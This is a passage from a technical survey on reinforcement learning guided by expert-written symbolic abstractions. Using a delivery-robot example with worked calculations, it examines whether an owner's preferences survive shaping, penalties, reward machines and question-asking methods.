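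Guan, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2022), in *Leveraging Approximate Symbolic Models for Reinforcement Learning via Skill Diversity*, apply this view to tasks with sparse rewards. Their method, Approximate Symbolic-Model Guided Reinforcement Learning, takes a symbolic planning model from an expert and allows for it to be partly wrong. In their main example, a robot must reach a green square behind a locked door. It has to pick up the red key, recharge at a dock and then open the door. The expert's model contains three mistakes:

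- It allows any key to open the door, but only the red one does.
- It does not mention the battery or the charging dock.
- It describes the door as still open once the robot is inside, but the door closes automatically.

An agent that tries to follow the plan action by action runs into all three. It picks up the nearest key, which is the wrong one. Even with the right key, it goes straight to the door and drains its battery. It can never complete the action "pass through door", because it looks for a state where the robot is inside and the door is still open.

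The model still correctly represents that the robot needs a key to open the door and that the door must be open before the robot can enter. The method is meant to extract this correct part and make up for the rest through exploration.

### What the model must still get right

As with reward machines, a labelling function connects the facts in the expert's model to the ground environment. Guan and colleagues call the model a "minimally viable task representation" if it meets two conditions:

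1. The goal facts hold together in at least some of the real goal states, and in no other states.
2. At least one run that reaches the goal in the ground environment makes the facts true in the order given by at least one of the model's plans.

Here, one fact precedes another if it is true at some point before the other first becomes true. The model may also allow any number of plans that would fail, and no action has to work exactly as the expert described it. A real run can make "door ajar" and "in the final room" both true, though not at the same time. The expert's mistake about the door does no harm, because the two facts are effects of the same action and the condition doesn't order them.

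The agent does not need to know which plan is workable to use landmarks, because they are facts that must become true in every plan. If the robot has a key before the door opens in every plan, this is also true of the workable plan. At least one successful run therefore reaches the landmarks in the order that all the plans share.

An existing planning algorithm finds the landmarks efficiently. Guan and colleagues keep only the goal and the landmarks that are preconditions of actions. This removes "door ajar", which every plan makes true but no action requires. In a version of the household model that includes charging, "has key" comes before both "door open" and "charged". Both come before "in the final room", which comes before "at the destination". The model doesn't specify whether the agent opens the door or charges first, so the agent samples an order each time.

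### Two skills for one landmark

A landmark can hold in ground states that are very different for the task. "Door open" is true whether the robot's battery is full or empty, and the quickest way to open the door leaves it empty. The agent therefore learns several skills for each landmark and gives them an incentive to end in different ground states. Let Z be the skill that the agent used and G the ground state in which it ended. The skills should minimise the conditional entropy

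H(Z | G) = −Σ p(g) Σ p(z | g) log₂ p(z | g),

where the outer sum runs over end states g and the inner one over skills z. It measures how uncertain an observer would be about which skill the agent had used, after seeing only where it ended. Suppose there are two skills and the agent uses them equally often. If both end with the door open and the battery empty, H(Z | G) is 1 bit. If one of them ends with the battery charged, the end state identifies the skill and H(Z | G) is 0.

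During training, a skill receives no reward until it reaches the landmark. It then receives

1 + α log p(z | s),

where p(z | s) is the share of arrivals in state s that came from this skill. The logarithm is never positive, and α is small enough to keep the total above zero, so any way of reaching the landmark is better than none. With α = 0.5 and natural logarithms, a skill that shares its end state equally with another receives 0.65, while a skill with an end state of its own receives 1. With γ = 0.99, this difference is worth a detour of up to 42 steps. If recharging takes less than that, one of the two skills can gain by visiting the dock on its way to the door.

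An upper learner chooses a skill for each landmark in turn. It receives the sparse reward when the robot reaches the destination and, in practice, a bonus of 1 for each landmark. Because the skills are diverse, the agent tries opening the door both with and without a charged battery. Only the skill that opens it with a charged battery leads on to the destination, so the upper learner comes to prefer that skill because of the sparse reward. The agent therefore learns to account for the battery even though the expert's model omits it.

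The agent can start with a few skills and add more until it finds no new end states. This works less well when ground states differ in many trivial ways. In a building full of lamps, the agent could learn skills that all open the door and differ only in which lamps are switched on. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that such differences could make the search very long in a large state space.

### The household, Minecraft and Mario tasks

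The method was tested on four tasks in three environments. The Minecraft task is to build a ladder from planks and sticks. The Mario task is a modified version of Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player must go down to collect two keys and come back up to open a door.

| Task | What the expert gets wrong | What an agent with one skill per landmark learns |
|---|---|---|
| Household, version 1 | Knows about charging but thinks any key works | To pick up the nearest key |
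| Household, version 2 | Leaves out charging and the lock | To open the door without recharging |
| Minecraft | Thinks one piece of wood is enough | To collect one piece |
| Mario | Leaves out a tube leading down, a hidden key and the fact that the ladder breaks after one use | To go down by the ladder and ignore the hidden key |

The comparison included four other agents. One learned a policy for each action in the expert's plans, and another learned a single skill for each landmark. A third used plan-based shaping, with the number of landmarks reached as the potential, and the last learned from the sparse reward alone. Guan and colleagues trained every agent with ten random seeds and ran each final policy ten times. Their method solved all four tasks with high success rates, and all the other agents failed.

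The agent with one skill per landmark is the most informative comparison because it had the same landmarks and the same kind of upper learner as the full method. Its failure is good evidence that the diverse skills made the difference. When the expert's model was complete and correct, both of these agents and the plan-following agent succeeded every time, so the extra skills did not prevent success when they weren't needed. The full method also succeeded 90% of the time on a version of Mario in which the agent saw images.

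However, all the environments are small. In each task, the expert overlooks a difference between ground states that satisfy the same landmark, which is the kind of mistake the method's diverse skills can make up for. Every model also meets the two conditions, so the experiments do not show what happens when an expert's model fails to meet them.

### Which preferences pass through the landmarks

Guan and colleagues say that the expert's advice may include human preferences and safety constraints as well as knowledge of the task. Their experiments contain no such preferences, but the method would pass one to the agent only if it appeared as a fact or ordering shared by every plan.

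| What the owner wants | How the owner writes it | What the agent receives |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee before mail | "Deliver mail" requires "coffee delivered" | The order |
| The corridor, unless it is much longer | Crossing the wet floor costs 15 and the corridor costs 12 | Nothing |
| The corridor in all cases | "Deliver" requires "has been in the corridor" | A visit to the corridor |
| The office door shut afterwards | "Deliver" makes "door shut" true | Nothing |

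The method does not use costs, so it loses them. The wet floor and the corridor each appear in only some plans, so neither is a landmark, whatever the owner thinks of them. The filter that removed the false belief "door ajar" also removes the wish for a shut door, because no later action needs either effect.

Landmarks cannot express prohibitions on where the robot goes, only places it must visit. Suppose the owner writes that crossing the wet floor makes "wheels dry" false, and that delivery requires dry wheels. In the expert's model, this rules out crossing the wet floor. But "wheels dry" is already true when the robot sets off, so the agent counts the landmark as reached and can then cross the wet floor. Safety constraints are usually prohibitions, so most would be lost in the same way.

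Diverse skills do not recover these preferences. They compensated for the battery's absence from the abstraction because a robot with an empty battery fails, and the sparse reward reflects that failure. A robot that crosses the wet floor still reaches its goal. The agent may well learn one skill for the wet floor and another for the corridor, but the upper learner receives the same reward for both. The method can therefore fill gaps in the expert's knowledge that affect success, but it cannot recover preferences the expert left out.

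A preference that the abstraction does capture becomes a strict requirement. Training runs stop when the agent fails to reach the next landmark, so it never learns a route that skips one. The expert's false beliefs become requirements too. In the household model with charging, for instance, the expert lists a key as a precondition for charging. This could be a fact about the dock, a habit or a wish, but whichever it is, the agent must collect a key before charging.

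Some false beliefs would make the task impossible. If the expert wrote that the robot must switch on a light before opening the door, and the switch was in the locked room, every run would get stuck at the light. The model would then fail the second condition, but the agent has no way to check this because it cannot tell an unreachable landmark from one it has not found yet.

Guan and colleagues reply that the condition is "normative", meaning that the guarantee applies when the condition holds, and they do not try to provide a test for it. They also argue that the condition is easy to meet, because only one successful run has to match, and they prove that it holds for any abstraction derived from the ground environment that keeps goal states separate from the rest. That proof is less reassuring for a model that a person wrote from memory, which may not correspond to the environment at all.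 For such models, the best defence is that the condition is much weaker than the one in earlier methods, which needed the actions themselves to work.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

Landmarks leave out an expert's costs and rewards, but an agent can treat those costs and rewards as evidence too. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) point out in *Inverse Reward Design* that a designer writes a reward with particular situations in mind. In their example, the designer of a mobile robot expects only grass and dirt paths, so the reward has no penalty for lava. A robot that takes the reward literally may drive through lava on its way to the target. A robot that knows which environment the designer had in mind can recognise that the missing penalty is not evidence about whether the designer wants it to avoid lava, because a reward with that penalty would have produced the same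 behaviour in that environment.

In their model, the reward of a run ξ is wᵀφ(ξ), where φ(ξ) counts features such as squares of grass and w gives the weight of each. The designer has true weights w* but writes down w̃, with probability

P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(β E[w*ᵀφ(ξ)]).

The expectation is over the runs that w̃ produces in the designer's environment. A designer is therefore more likely to write weights that lead to behaviour they would really value there, and β expresses how reliably they do so. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible w*. One approximation can be interpreted as the robot working out how it would behave in the designer's environment under the written reward, then learning from that behaviour as if the designer had demonstrated it β times.

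The robot also needs a way to act on its uncertainty. Suppose the delivery robot's owner set a penalty of 1 per step while thinking of a dry building, and the short route now crosses two wet squares. The robot considers extra penalties of 0, 0.5 and 2 per wet square equally likely. The short route takes 10 steps, so its total reward is −10, −11 or −14, while the total for the 12-step corridor is −12. The short route averages −11.67, so a robot that maximises expected reward crosses the wet floor. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead plan for the worst case among the likely rewards, which here means taking the corridor.

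They tested this in a grid world whose training maps contained no lava and whose test maps were 5% lava. The robot avoided the lava when it had a separate feature for each type of terrain. It did about as well when it had only 50 raw measurements per square and the designer had fitted the reward to samples of the familiar terrain. It did worse when the designer's reward depended on a classifier for that terrain, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

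Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a drawback of this caution. A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid a pot of gold or, in the owner's building, a new covered walkway. They expect that robots will have to ask the designer follow-up questions. The method also assumes that the designer understands the environment they have in mind, but many of the mistakes in experts' models are misunderstandings of that environment.

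### Why one reward may not fit two models

Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, drop this assumption. They distinguish the human's model of the task from the robot's, which they assume is accurate. People choose a reward because, in their own model, it leads to the behaviour they expect, but the same reward can lead to different behaviour in the robot's model.

Mechergui and Sreedharan's main example is an agent with two switches, one leading to a safe end state and the other to an unsafe one. A supervisor wants the agent to reach the safe state but is mistaken about which switch leads there. A reward that gives the right result in the supervisor's model must favour the switch that really leads to the unsafe state, while a reward that gives the right result in reality must favour the other switch, and the supervisor would reject that reward as a mistake. No reward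 satisfies the supervisor's expectation both in their model and in reality, which proves the paper's first theorem, that such a reward does not always exist. They conclude that searching for one true reward, as inverse reward design does, cannot work in general.

The example depends on the paper's attaching each reward to a state and an action. The agent takes no action in the end states, so the supervisor can only reward pressing a switch. If the supervisor could reward reaching the safe state, one reward would work in both models, because an agent that knows the switches would press the right one. The theorem is correct, but it does not show that the problem is common.

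The theorem matters most for rewards attached to actions, which include the costs in many abstract models. Suppose the owner gives the lobby a cost of 15 and the corridor a cost of 12 because they believe the lobby floor is wet. If the cleaners have mopped the corridor instead, the robot will follow these costs through the water, even though the owner's underlying expectation that it will stay off wet floors is still valid.

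Mechergui and Sreedharan write each expectation as a limit ⟨S, ○, k⟩ on how often the agent visits a set of states S, where ○ is one of <, >, ≤, ≥ and =, and k is a number. Visits are discounted, so one on step t counts as γ^t. "Never enter the wet area" becomes ⟨wet squares, =, 0⟩ and "pass the reception desk" becomes ⟨reception, >, 0⟩. A reward is misspecified if it meets all the expectations in the human's model but at least one optimal policy in the robot's model violates one of them. The robot then aims to find a policy that meets the expectations in its own model, or to recognise that none exists.

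### Inferring the expectations and asking about them

The robot knows the written reward and, by assumption, the human's model, but not the human's expectations. The paper's four-step algorithm handles two kinds of expectations, states to avoid and states to visit.

1. **List the states that may be forbidden.** If an optimal policy in the human's model visits a state, the human cannot have meant to forbid it. All the states that no optimal policy visits remain candidates.
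2. **List the states that may be required.** These are the states that every optimal policy in the human's model visits.
3. **Look for a policy that respects both lists.** In the robot's own model, a linear program finds a policy with as few violations as possible. If there are none, the robot uses that policy without asking anything.
4. **Ask about a conflict.** Otherwise, the robot picks a state that causes a violation and asks "Do I need to avoid this?" or "Do I need to visit this?" It updates the lists and returns to step 3.

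For example, suppose the delivery robot's owner believes that the corridor takes 8 steps and the lobby 10, and writes a reward only for arriving. The corridor is optimal in the owner's model, so the owner may require the robot to visit its squares and may forbid the rest of the building. In reality the corridor takes 12 steps. A robot that only maximised the reward would cross the lobby, but this algorithm sends it along the corridor without asking the owner. If a trolley blocks the corridor and the only way around is through a storeroom, the robot asks whether it must visit the blocked square or avoid the storeroom.

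Mechergui and Sreedharan tested the algorithm on five kinds of grid world, each in four sizes with five random layouts. They altered the human's model slightly in each case, for example by leaving out a moving walkway or misplacing obstacles. The table gives the averages for the largest grids. The last column gives the results for a modified version of inverse reward design, which asks no questions.

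| Environment | Grid | Questions asked | Time in seconds | Expectations violated by modified inverse reward design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walkway | 11×11 | 14.3 | 139 | 3.6 |
| Obstacles | 11×11 | 11.8 | 135 | 6.0 |
| Four rooms | 12×12 | 4.4 | 225 | 1.0 |
| Puddle | 11×11 | 2.4 | 133 | 1.3 |
| Maze | 9×9 | 7.5 | 35 | 1.4 |

The algorithm is guaranteed not to choose a policy that violates an expectation if its assumptions hold and the human answers correctly. Minimax-regret querying, an earlier question-based method, did not solve any of the problems within 30 minutes.

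The comparison with inverse reward design is less decisive than it looks, because the modified version skipped the step that infers a probability for each possible reward. Instead, it received the two lists of candidate states and maximised a fixed reward that was high for one list and negative for the other. The result shows that such a reward leads to violations that asking questions would prevent, but not how well the original method would have done with its full inference and its planning for the worst case.

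Answering questions takes up a person's time, but Mechergui and Sreedharan reply that the algorithm asks far fewer questions than there are states. It asked fourteen on a grid of 121 squares, which is still a lot for one task. In these tests, the program that generated the task also answered the questions, so the answers were immediate and always right.

Guan and colleagues note that repeated human supervision can be burdensome, so they ask the expert nothing after the expert has written the model. They add that supervision could supplement their method where it is available. But a robot that never asks the expert anything cannot learn a preference that has no effect on whether it completes the task.

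A more basic difficulty is that an owner can expect something without preferring it. The owner who thought the corridor took 8 steps may have expected the robot to use it only because it seemed fastest. If so, the owner would prefer the 10-step lobby route, but the robot takes the 12-step corridor without asking. Another owner might dislike wet floors but believe that the only way to the office is across one. Every optimal policy in this owner's model crosses the wet floor, so the robot treats those squares as possibly required and crosses them without asking, even if its own model includes a dry corridor. In both cases, asking would have served the owner better, but the algorithm had no reason to ask because the robot violated no expectation as the paper defines it.

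The algorithm also needs an exact copy of the human's model and assumes that the human plans perfectly within it. An extension in the paper's appendix allows for people who sometimes expect a policy that is good but not optimal. A state is then a candidate for the forbidden list if any plausible policy avoids it, and for the required list if any plausible policy visits it. The guarantee still holds, but the lists can grow, which can lead to more questions. Mechergui and Sreedharan name the need to know the human's model in advance as a limitation, and say that future reinforcement learning methods could relax this requirement.

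### Questions without an exact model of the expert

*Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2025) requires only a set of models that the user might have. In its example, a tourist asks for directions to an art museum without knowing that the city has a metro. The tourist expects to cross the river and walk through the city centre, and may be looking forward to it, but doesn't say so because it seems unavoidable. States that every successful run must pass through are called "bottlenecks", and are the equivalent for states of what landmarks are for facts. Guan and colleagues treat the landmarks in the expert's model as requirements, whereas Tulli and colleagues treat bottlenecks as things that the user might want, and have the robot ask about them if it cannot satisfy them all.

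They choose questions to keep the expected total as low as possible. The expected cost of asking about a state s is

C(s) + P(s is wanted) × V(if wanted) + P(s is not wanted) × V(if not wanted),

where C(s) is the cost of the question and V is the expected cost of the questions that would still remain. V is zero once the robot can satisfy every remaining possibility, or knows that it cannot satisfy the user. They prove that it is optimal to begin with the bottlenecks that the robot cannot reach under any policy.

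On 4×4 grids, this reduced the average number of questions to between 2.0 and 3.3, from between 3.7 and 4.8 when asking about every bottleneck. On 8×8 grids, the average fell from 11.6 to 3.2 in three of the four environments and did not fall in the fourth. Each configuration had only three runs, and no human users took part. If the robot can visit every bottleneck, it does so without asking, so a tourist in a hurry may still have to cross the river on foot. Tulli and colleagues suggest testing whether people would accept more questions in return for a more efficient robot.

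The same ambiguity arises when people demonstrate a task instead of describing it. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, consider a person who teaches a robot arm to carry a coffee cup past a laptop. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright, so the distance to the laptop varies from one demonstration to the next. The robot cannot tell whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or was too busy to attend to it. In their model, the probability of demonstrating a run τ is

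P(τ) ∝ exp(Σ βᵢ θᵢ φᵢ(τ)),

where θᵢ is how much feature i matters to the person and βᵢ is how much attention they paid to it. Only the product of the two affects the demonstrations. If βᵢ is zero, every value of θᵢ fits them equally well, so more demonstrations of the same kind would not help.

One method for learning from demonstrations looks for features that vary more across demonstrations than they would if the person had been controlling them. A language model narrows these down to features people are likely to care about. The robot then names the uncertain feature and asks for new demonstrations that take it into account. In a user study with a real robot arm, people gave more informative demonstrations after this explanation than they did without guidance or after watching the robot. This is direct evidence that people can supply a missing preference when a robot asks about it specifically.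 The approach would be harder to apply to a written abstraction, because a feature the expert never mentioned leaves no variation for the robot to detect.

Language models could take over finding the right question. Sikes and Sreedharan (2026), in *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, gave several of them a robot's planning model, a human's mistaken version of it and the plan the human expected, and asked them to identify goals the human had not stated. In the motivating example, a bank customer asks a chatbot to pay the rent. The customer expects it to schedule a credit card payment for the end of the month, but it immediately empties their current account.

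When Sikes and Sreedharan asked the models directly for the human's goals, none asked a question first, partly because the prompts called for an immediate answer. Qwen3.5-27B, the strongest model in the main results, found 75% of the hidden goals in a planning domain about rovers, but its full list of goals was correct in only 52% of cases. In a domain about satellites, it found 55% of the hidden goals, and its full list was correct in 12% of cases. The tested models had at most 70 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest current systems.

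In another experiment, Sikes and Sreedharan told the models to ask questions before answering, and performance improved greatly in some domains. Another language model played the human and was given the complete list of goals. The experiment therefore tests whether models can ask useful questions, but not whether a person who has never thought about the matter could answer them.

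## Does the expert's preference survive training?

Suppose the delivery robot trains until it finds the best policy for the reward it receives. With γ = 0.99, the 10-step route across the wet floor has a return of 0.9135 and the 12-step dry corridor has a return of 0.8953. The owner prefers the corridor, so the expert's abstraction has to more than make up the 0.0182 difference.

### The robot under each method

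Potential-based shaping doesn't change the gap between the two routes' returns. If the abstract model gives the corridor a cost of 12 and the wet floor a cost of 15, the starting state has a potential of −12 and the goal has a potential of 0. The potentials in between cancel, so shaping adds 12 to both returns, giving 12.9135 for the wet floor and 12.8953 for the corridor. Another potential would add a different amount, but the same amount to both routes. A fully trained robot therefore crosses the wet floor. Subgoals change what the robot tries during training but not this result, as Jewett and Saisubramanian proved for their method.

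If both routes took 10 steps, each would have a return of 0.9135, and shaping would preserve the tie. The robot's final route would then depend on the course of learning, such as which route it found first. A preference encoded in the potential could have a lasting effect because the sparse reward would not counteract it.

The expert could instead subtract 0.01 from the reward for each step on the wet floor, which the robot crosses on steps 4 to 6. This price does not have the potential-based form, so it does not cancel:

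0.9135 − 0.01 × (0.99³ + 0.99⁴ + 0.99⁵) = 0.9135 − 0.0288 = 0.8847.

The corridor now has the higher return. The sum in brackets is 2.882, so the two routes have equal returns when the penalty is 0.0182 / 2.882, or about 0.0063 per step. If the routes were equally long, any penalty above zero would be enough to break the tie. Wu, Kang and Yin (2026) show this in *IncentRL* with a similar tie between two actions.

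The expert can also calculate a penalty per wet step from the abstract model, where the owner's dislike of tracks accounts for 3 of the wet floor's total penalty of 15. A penalty of 0.0094 per wet step reproduces the 3, because it makes the 10-step crossing exactly as good as a 13-step dry route.

Rewarding the corridor is riskier than penalising the wet floor. Wang and colleagues warn that a bonus repeated at every step can favour longer runs. Suppose the robot receives 0.01 for each step in the corridor, and the direct route to the office passes through the corridor on steps 3 to 10. The direct route then has a return of 0.9711, but staying in the corridor forever has a return of 0.9801, so under the best policy the robot never delivers anything.

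A reward machine can be stricter than a penalty. If it gives a reward of 1 for arriving dry and nothing for arriving wet, the wet route has a return of 0. The table compares these methods, and its last column shows what happens when a trolley blocks the corridor that is open in the expert's model.

| Method | Return of wet route | Return of corridor | Route after full training | If the corridor is blocked |
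|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse reward only | 0.9135 | 0.8953 | Wet floor | Delivers across the wet floor |
| Potential, with or without subgoals | 12.9135 | 12.8953 | Wet floor | Delivers across the wet floor |
| Price of 0.01 per wet step | 0.8847 | 0.8953 | Corridor | Delivers across the wet floor |
| Machine with a reward of 0.95 for a wet arrival | 0.8678 | 0.8953 | Corridor | Delivers across the wet floor |
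| Machine with no reward for a wet arrival | 0 | 0.8953 | Corridor | Has no reason to deliver |

The strict machine gives the robot no reward however long it trains with the corridor blocked. This is the right result only if the owner would rather have no delivery than tracks on the floor. A robot that treats the abstraction as an incomplete account of the owner's wishes could ask the owner which they prefer.

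The penalty can also be too high. Above about 0.317 per step, the total penalty for crossing the wet floor exceeds the value of the delivery, so a robot with a blocked corridor does best by staying where it is. Wu and colleagues prove more generally that as the weight on a preference grows, the optimal policy approaches the lowest possible preference penalty, and maximises the task reward only among policies that achieve it. With any per-step penalty between 0.0063 and 0.317, this robot avoids the wet floor when the corridor is open and still makes the delivery when the corridor is blocked.

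### Protection from mistakes and loss of preferences

No potential can change the optimal policy. Müller and Kudenko note that this holds even when the potential is incorrect, and it also holds whatever the expert's reasons for choosing it. Neither the expert's errors nor their preferences can therefore change which policy is optimal.

Jewett and Saisubramanian want the abstractions in Goal-Conditioned Reward Shaping to carry users' preferences, but they also conclude that training would eventually overcome the bias of even very inaccurate abstract models. A preference that conflicts with the sparse reward is part of that bias, so training would overcome it too.

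Jiang, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2020), in *Temporal-Logic-Based Reward Shaping for Continuing Learning Tasks*, gave a simulated cleaning robot the rule "always stay in the kitchen". They compared shielding, which blocks any action that would break the rule, with a form of potential-based shaping. When only the kitchen needed cleaning, both methods learned much faster than an agent without the rule. When the corridor sometimes needed cleaning as well, the shielded robot never discovered this, while the shaped robot learned to break the rule and clean the corridor too. Whether that result is a success depends on whether the expert gave the rule as advice or as a requirement.

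Jiang and colleagues count this as recovery from imperfect advice, which is correct if the rule was a guess about where dirt appears. But if the owner wanted to keep the robot out of the corridor, perhaps because people trip over it, the shielded robot did the right thing and the shaped robot learned to disobey. The experiment measured average reward, which doesn't show which case applies.

Fading the advice out has the same effect. The method in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) lets an expert's advice directly influence which actions the agent chooses, without changing the reward, and reduces that influence to zero during training. The agent found the optimal policy even with a bad expert. A good expert's preference would also disappear by the end of training unless the reward happened to support it.

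A penalty offers less protection from mistakes than a potential, but it limits the damage. Wu and colleagues show that the task return lost is at most the penalty weight multiplied by the reduction in discounted preference cost. For the robot, this bound is 0.01 × 2.882 = 0.0288, and the actual loss is 0.0182. If the owner turns out not to mind tracks, the mistake reduces task return by 0.0182 on each delivery.

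They also give a condition that guarantees a penalty will leave the original optimal policy unchanged. Here it covers no penalty above 0.00018 per step, although the robot would keep crossing the wet floor at any penalty below 0.0063. The condition is useful to someone who wants to guide training without changing the optimal policy, but for this owner it guarantees only that the penalty is too low to stop the robot from crossing the wet floor. Wu and colleagues observe that whether to preserve the original policy depends on whether a preference is meant as guidance or as an additional requirement of the task.

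An expert could use both forms by putting beliefs about doors and distances into a potential and the owner's dislike of tracks into a penalty. Training would then overcome mistakes about the building, while the penalty would keep its effect. This seems the most sensible design, but it requires the expert to say how much of the value of 15 reflects a preference. An expert who chose 15 because it seemed about right may not be able to do that.

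### If training stops early

These calculations assume that the robot finds the optimal policy, but real training often ends before then. Even with a perfect potential, many of Müller and Kudenko's grid agents did not learn the optimal policy before training ended.

A preference in the potential may therefore last a long time in practice. Suppose the robot has learned to use the corridor and, by its current estimates, turning back is the best move from every wet square. It has four possible moves and takes a random one on 5% of its steps. To cross three wet squares, it must make at least three random moves in a row in the right direction, which has a probability of (0.05/4)³, or one in 512,000, on each attempt. The robot could make deliveries for years without finding out that the wet route has a higher return.

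But early stopping doesn't preserve preferences any better than it preserves mistakes. One expert might give the wet floor a cost of 15 because the owner dislikes tracks, and another might give it the same cost because they wrongly believe that wet floors slow the robot down. If the two robots train in the same building with the same potential and algorithm, they are equally likely to use the corridor at every stage of training.

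Neural networks add another source of uncertainty because their estimates of return contain errors. The wet route leads by 0.0182, about 2% of the return, so the ranking reverses if the network underestimates the wet route by 0.01 (0.9035) and overestimates the corridor by 0.01 (0.9053). The errors need not favour the owner, and they can also undo a preference that the expert put into the reward. With a penalty of 0.01, the corridor leads by only 0.0106. Raising the penalty to 0.05 increases the lead to 0.126, so an expert who expects imperfect training should set it well above the value at which the two routes have equal returns.

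The best evidence that something other than the reward can determine which good policy an agent learns comes from walking robots. In *MPC-Injection*, Xing, Ree and Plancher (2026) used a planning controller to generate examples of a desired gait and added them to the agent's stored training experience, without changing the reward. Without these examples, a simulated two-legged walker learned to scoot along the ground on its torso. When a quarter of the stored experience came from the controller, it learned to walk upright, with a similar return, in all five training runs with each of two algorithms. A four-legged robot learned to trot in all five runs, and when the researchers replaced the trotting examples with bounding ones, it learned to bound.

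This last change is strong evidence that the examples determined the gait. However, the preference came from the controller's cost function rather than an abstraction, and the gaits had similar returns, as in the tie between two 10-step routes. The walker also did not learn a regular gait when half or more of the experience came from the controller.

Xing and colleagues predict that the effect may weaken with longer training, because the examples add little once the agent's own experience resembles them. Their preliminary tests on the four-legged robot are consistent with this but not conclusive. As one remedy, they suggest considering the agent's current gait when deciding when to stop training. For the delivery robot, someone would have to monitor whether it still uses the corridor. Anyone who can detect wet crossings could also penalize them, which would be more reliable than stopping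 training at the right moment.

### What researchers have measured

No published experiment appears to have trained an agent with a preference written into its task abstraction and then measured how often the agent follows that preference when it conflicts with the sparse reward. The closest comparison involves the posture of a running robot.

Jeon, Heim and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, trained a simulated humanoid to follow speed commands. They chose a target body height of 0.60 m and rewarded the robot for staying near it, either directly or in potential form. The robot trained with the direct reward ran at an average height of 0.596 m, much closer to the target than the 0.639 m average of the robot trained with the potential.

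One complication is that they set the discount in the shaping term to 1 because training was unstable otherwise, although the agent itself used 0.99. The shaping term then splits into two parts:

Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [0.99Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] + 0.01Φ(s′).

The bracketed term is ordinary potential-based shaping, and the rest is a small direct reward. The direct version also gave height twice the weight, so this leftover reward was 1/200 as large as the one in the direct version. It probably had little influence on the robot's height, and the result fits the theory. But the height comparison did not include a robot trained without the height term, so it does not show whether the potential affected height.

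Both forms also corrected a fault in the robot's gait. Without the extra terms, the robot ran with its legs turned inward, which probably helped it avoid falling early in training but seemed to make it less stable in fast turns. This is weak evidence that a potential can preserve a preference, because straighter legs probably also helped the robot earn the original reward.

Jeon and colleagues recommend the potential form because it is easier to tune. When they varied each weight from a tenth to ten times its normal value, performance changed far less with potentials than with direct rewards. This is convenient if the terms are only meant to help the robot learn, but an owner with a preference might see it as a drawback, because increasing the weight would do little to make the robot follow the preference more closely.

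*Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) gives direct evidence that a preference can survive training when it changes the reward. In its experiment, a simulated arm normally moved clockwise to a target because that path was the most efficient. The researchers learned a second reward from examples labelled to favour counterclockwise movement and added it to the task reward. The arm then moved counterclockwise, even though this earned less task reward. This was a single toy experiment, and the preference came from labelled movements instead of a written abstraction, but the delivery robot faces the same kind of conflict between preference and task reward.

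In Wu and colleagues' own experiment on an 8×8 DoorKey grid, agents trained with a small penalty for distance from the goal succeeded 98% of the time, compared with 90.5% for agents trained without it, averaged over three training runs. The "preference" was to be near the goal, where every successful agent ends up anyway. Wu and colleagues have also designed a comparison of six rewards, including a potential-based one and a direct distance penalty, with ten training runs for each in the final test. Results were pending in September 2026. The comparison will show which reward helps agents succeed, but it will not test a preference between two ways of succeeding.

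### An experiment that would decide the matter

To test Goal-Conditioned Reward Shaping and the other methods, researchers would swap the abstract costs, retrain the delivery robot and count its routes. They would train a separate robot for each setup: the sparse reward alone, a potential, a potential with subgoals, a penalty and a reward machine.

The researchers would need a score separate from the reward, like the one in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017). In one of that paper's environments, the agent receives a reward for reaching a goal, while a separate performance function also subtracts 5 if the agent has pushed a box against a wall and 10 if the box is in a corner. For the delivery robot, the score would be the share of successful deliveries that follow the owner's preferred route.

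The difference in length between the routes should also vary, for example from 0 to 2 to 6 steps, because theory predicts that the potential has a lasting effect only when the routes are equally long. Training should continue long after the success rate has levelled off, with the route checked regularly. If robots with a potential still used a corridor that was two steps longer after ten times the usual training, preferences would be more durable in practice than the theorem suggests. If they gradually switched to the shorter route, experts could rely on potentials only to choose between equally long routes. Each condition would need perhaps 20 training runs, since a robot usually settles on one route and a 3–2 split among five runs would be very weak evidence of a preference.

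### Abstractions learned from the environment alone

Some agents build their own abstractions, which removes the expert's mistakes but also the source of the preference. If two owners have identical buildings and sparse rewards, but only one dislikes tracks, robots that learn only from these buildings receive the same data. They therefore have no basis for learning a different abstraction for each owner, though a robot might still take the route its owner prefers by chance.

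Some methods even remove the distinction that the owner would need. *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026) explains that bisimulation, a classic approach, merges two states if every action gives the same immediate reward in both and leads to the same merged states with the same probabilities. Bisimulation would therefore merge a wet square and a dry square if both are five steps from the office and the robot's moves have matching effects in each. Merging them loses no information about the sparse reward, but a planner that uses the merged states cannot keep the robot off the wet square.

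An abstraction can retain more if it does not depend on the reward. *Causal Dynamics Learning for Task-Independent State Abstraction* (2022) notes that an abstraction learned for opening door A may contain only door A, which makes it useless for door B. Its method instead keeps every variable that the agent can control. It would keep tracks on the floor, because the robot makes them. The abstraction could represent how many tracks there are, but the robot could not learn from the data whether the owner wants fewer.

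Environments that people have already shaped are an exception. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, argue that a robot entering such an environment can learn from how people have arranged it. In small test environments, their algorithm inferred which side effects to avoid and how people wanted things organised. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) gives the example of a robot that can reach its goal by a paved path or across a carpet. If the carpet is untrodden, people have probably been avoiding it, so the robot should avoid it too.

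In this case the two owners' buildings would no longer be identical, because each owner's preference has left traces. But the robot still has to assume that people could have walked on the carpet and chose not to. A freshly mopped floor also has no footprints, whether or not the owner minds them.

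## What errors in an abstraction cost and how they are repaired

A person's abstraction can contain preferences that an agent would never find in the building, so an owner has good reason to repair a faulty abstraction instead of discarding it. The right repair depends on the kind of error, especially on whether the agent could discover it from its own experience.

### Errors that an agent can and cannot notice

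| Error | Example for the delivery robot | What fails | Could the robot notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
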